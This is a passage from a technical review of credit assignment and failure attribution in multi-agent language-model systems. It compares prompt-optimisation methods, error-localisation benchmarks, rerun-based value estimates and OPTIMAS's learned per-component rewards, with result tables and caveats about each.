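| Critic | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The critic role has the lowest average, so the optimiser rewrites its prompt while keeping the summary prompts fixed. It then holds the role prompts fixed and scores the summaries. If these get 0.9 and 0.4, it rewrites the second round's summary prompt, then repeats both steps. The solver made the worst single contribution in the table, in round 2, but its prompt isn't rewritten because its average is higher than the critic's. Averaging makes sense for finding a role that is weak throughout, since each role uses the same prompt in every round, but it can miss a single mistake that ruined the answer.

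The experiments use a simpler version of this scheme. A critic is given the correct answer and scores only the answer each agent gives in the final round. The optimiser then rewrites the two lowest-scoring roles. A summary prompt loses credit when the summary is wrong even though at least one agent was right. These are reasonable ways to find weak components, but they don't test whether a model can work out from a discussion which contribution mattered.

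The tests used multiple-choice questions, three models with seven or eight billion weights, and two existing designs for agent teams, DyLAN and LLM-Debate. Averaging over the twelve combinations of model and question set for each design gives:

| Method | DyLAN | LLM-Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| MIPRO | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| Credit-guided prompts | 44.2 | 47.9 |

The credit-guided prompts beat MIPRO in 18 of the 24 combinations, but scored below the original prompts in four. They started from prompts that MIPRO had already optimised, so part of their lead could come from the extra round of editing. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, because answers without a recognisable option letter count as wrong. For this reason, one model scored only about 12 per cent on four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

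These tasks are also only a mild test of assigning credit over time, because the optimised DyLAN system finished 81.6 per cent of 500 logged general-knowledge questions after the first round. As with RAPOA, the experiments include no finetuned team for comparison.

### Finding the decisive error

Comparing a model's diagnosis with a known answer is a direct way to test it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and step responsible. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

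Newer models have improved less than one might expect. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the test with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They also tested their own method, which maps how each step uses information from earlier ones and traces errors along those links. The ranges below cover the three models. In the second set of traces, researchers had deliberately inserted the error:

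| Failures | Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from real runs | One reading of the whole trace | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Collected from real runs | DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% |
| Inserted errors | One reading of the whole trace | 68–72% | 89–92% |
| Inserted errors | DeFA | 76–80% | 93–95% |

The second column of figures is encouraging for prompt optimisation. A system that restarts an agent must identify the exact step to restart from, but a prompt optimiser may produce the same instruction from a neighbouring step. For example, if an agent searches for the wrong day and then reports that there are no trains, either step could lead to an instruction to check the date.

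The high scores on inserted errors need more caution because the insertion can leave clues. *Who&When Pro*, the source of those traces, takes successful runs and adds an error that makes them fail, so the cause is known, as *ReCast* (2026) describes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without comparing it with any other. It found the inserted error in every trace from one of the benchmark's systems and in 95 per cent of traces from another. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole trace, found the error in 58.8 per cent of traces from the first system.

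GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to rely on these clues, since rewording the faulty step hardly changed its accuracy. Models finetuned on the benchmark did rely on one of them. They scored almost 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, a word-based classifier scored 65.7 per cent on inserted errors, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4.1, but 20.0 per cent on natural errors, compared with 54.5 for GPT-4.1. A developer choosing a model to diagnose real failures should therefore test it on natural errors.

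With real failures, the problem is instead that people disagree about the cause. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each trace. On a set of software tasks, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had dropped every trace on which no two agreed, so all three agreed on only about half of the remaining traces. Agreement was much higher on customer-service tasks. One reason for disagreement, according to *DoVer* (2025), is that an agent may try several approaches in one run and make a separate decisive error in each.

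### Rerunning the agent from each step

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid human labels by restarting the agent. They rebuild the state of the computer after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. The success rate estimates V, the same quantity as in the temporal-difference equation. The decisive step is the one where V falls most.

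They did this for 47 failed software repairs by a Qwen agent, using an average of 331 continuations per trace. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the same traces and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66 per cent of the steps they marked. Both GPT-6 models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, which suggests that they readily find fault with steps that do no lasting harm.

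These results are a problem for systems that decide when to restart an agent. Restarting at the step chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 per cent, while restarting at the step a model chose lowered it by 3 to 8 points. The results are less of a problem for prompt optimisation, because V measures each action against what the agent usually does.

Suppose an agent misreads a file in 90 per cent of its runs. It succeeds 5 per cent of the time after misreading the file and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. Just before that step, its chance of success, V, is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5 per cent. The mistake lowers V by only 7.5 points, to 5 per cent, but an instruction that prevented the mistake would raise overall success to 80 per cent. A model that marks this step therefore correctly identifies the habit most worth correcting, despite the small change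 in V.

The measurements are also noisy. Shen and colleagues used at least 16 continuations on each side of a marked step. With 16, a true fall from 55 to 45 per cent would show up as no fall about a third of the time, so some of the marked steps probably did matter. But noise can't explain why the models so rarely chose the step with the largest fall.

Better diagnosis seems to help with rewriting. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's findings into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from traces into written instructions for later tasks. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual analysis.

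### Learning a reward for each component

Running hundreds of continuations for every failed trace would cost far more than most prompt searches. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, use a limited number of reruns to train a model that predicts their results. For each component of a system, they sample two possible outputs, run the later components several times on each, and label the output that leads to the better average final score. A small language model then learns to score the component's outputs by minimising

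−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is its score for the better output, r⁻ its score for the worse one, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the better output scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The learned score serves as a local reward, so an optimiser can compare prompts for one component without running the whole system each time. Optimas also uses these rewards to train the weights of some components and to choose settings such as which model to call. It keeps a change only if the final score improves on a small validation set. It then updates the local rewards with reruns, because changing one component can alter what the others need from it.

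Wu and colleagues tested it on five systems, with a similar number of full runs for each method in this table:

| Task | Unoptimised | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

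Optimas improved all five systems, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of local rewards, because Optimas could change more than the prompts. On the medical questions, a method that only chose which model to use for each component scored 67.9, close to Optimas's 69.1.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the judgement of GPT-4o, which they gave 20 examples and asked to score component outputs. Given a pair of outputs, GPT-4o scored the one with the better expected result higher 49.5 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The learned rewards did so 78.0 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and two outputs from the same component can be hard to tell apart, so a current model might do better. But the learned rewards still have an advantage, because they are trained on what happened after each output, while a judge with a few examples has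 to guess.

Optimas needs components that it can rerun and score separately, and the systems it optimises pass information forward without loops. It would therefore need adapting for an agent that runs in a loop under a single prompt. Its rewards also depend on what the final metric scores highly. On HotpotQA, the learned reward gave higher scores to short answers, and the optimised prompt included an instruction to limit the answer's length. Short answers do well on a metric that penalises extra words, but a developer who wants explanations would have to change the metric first.
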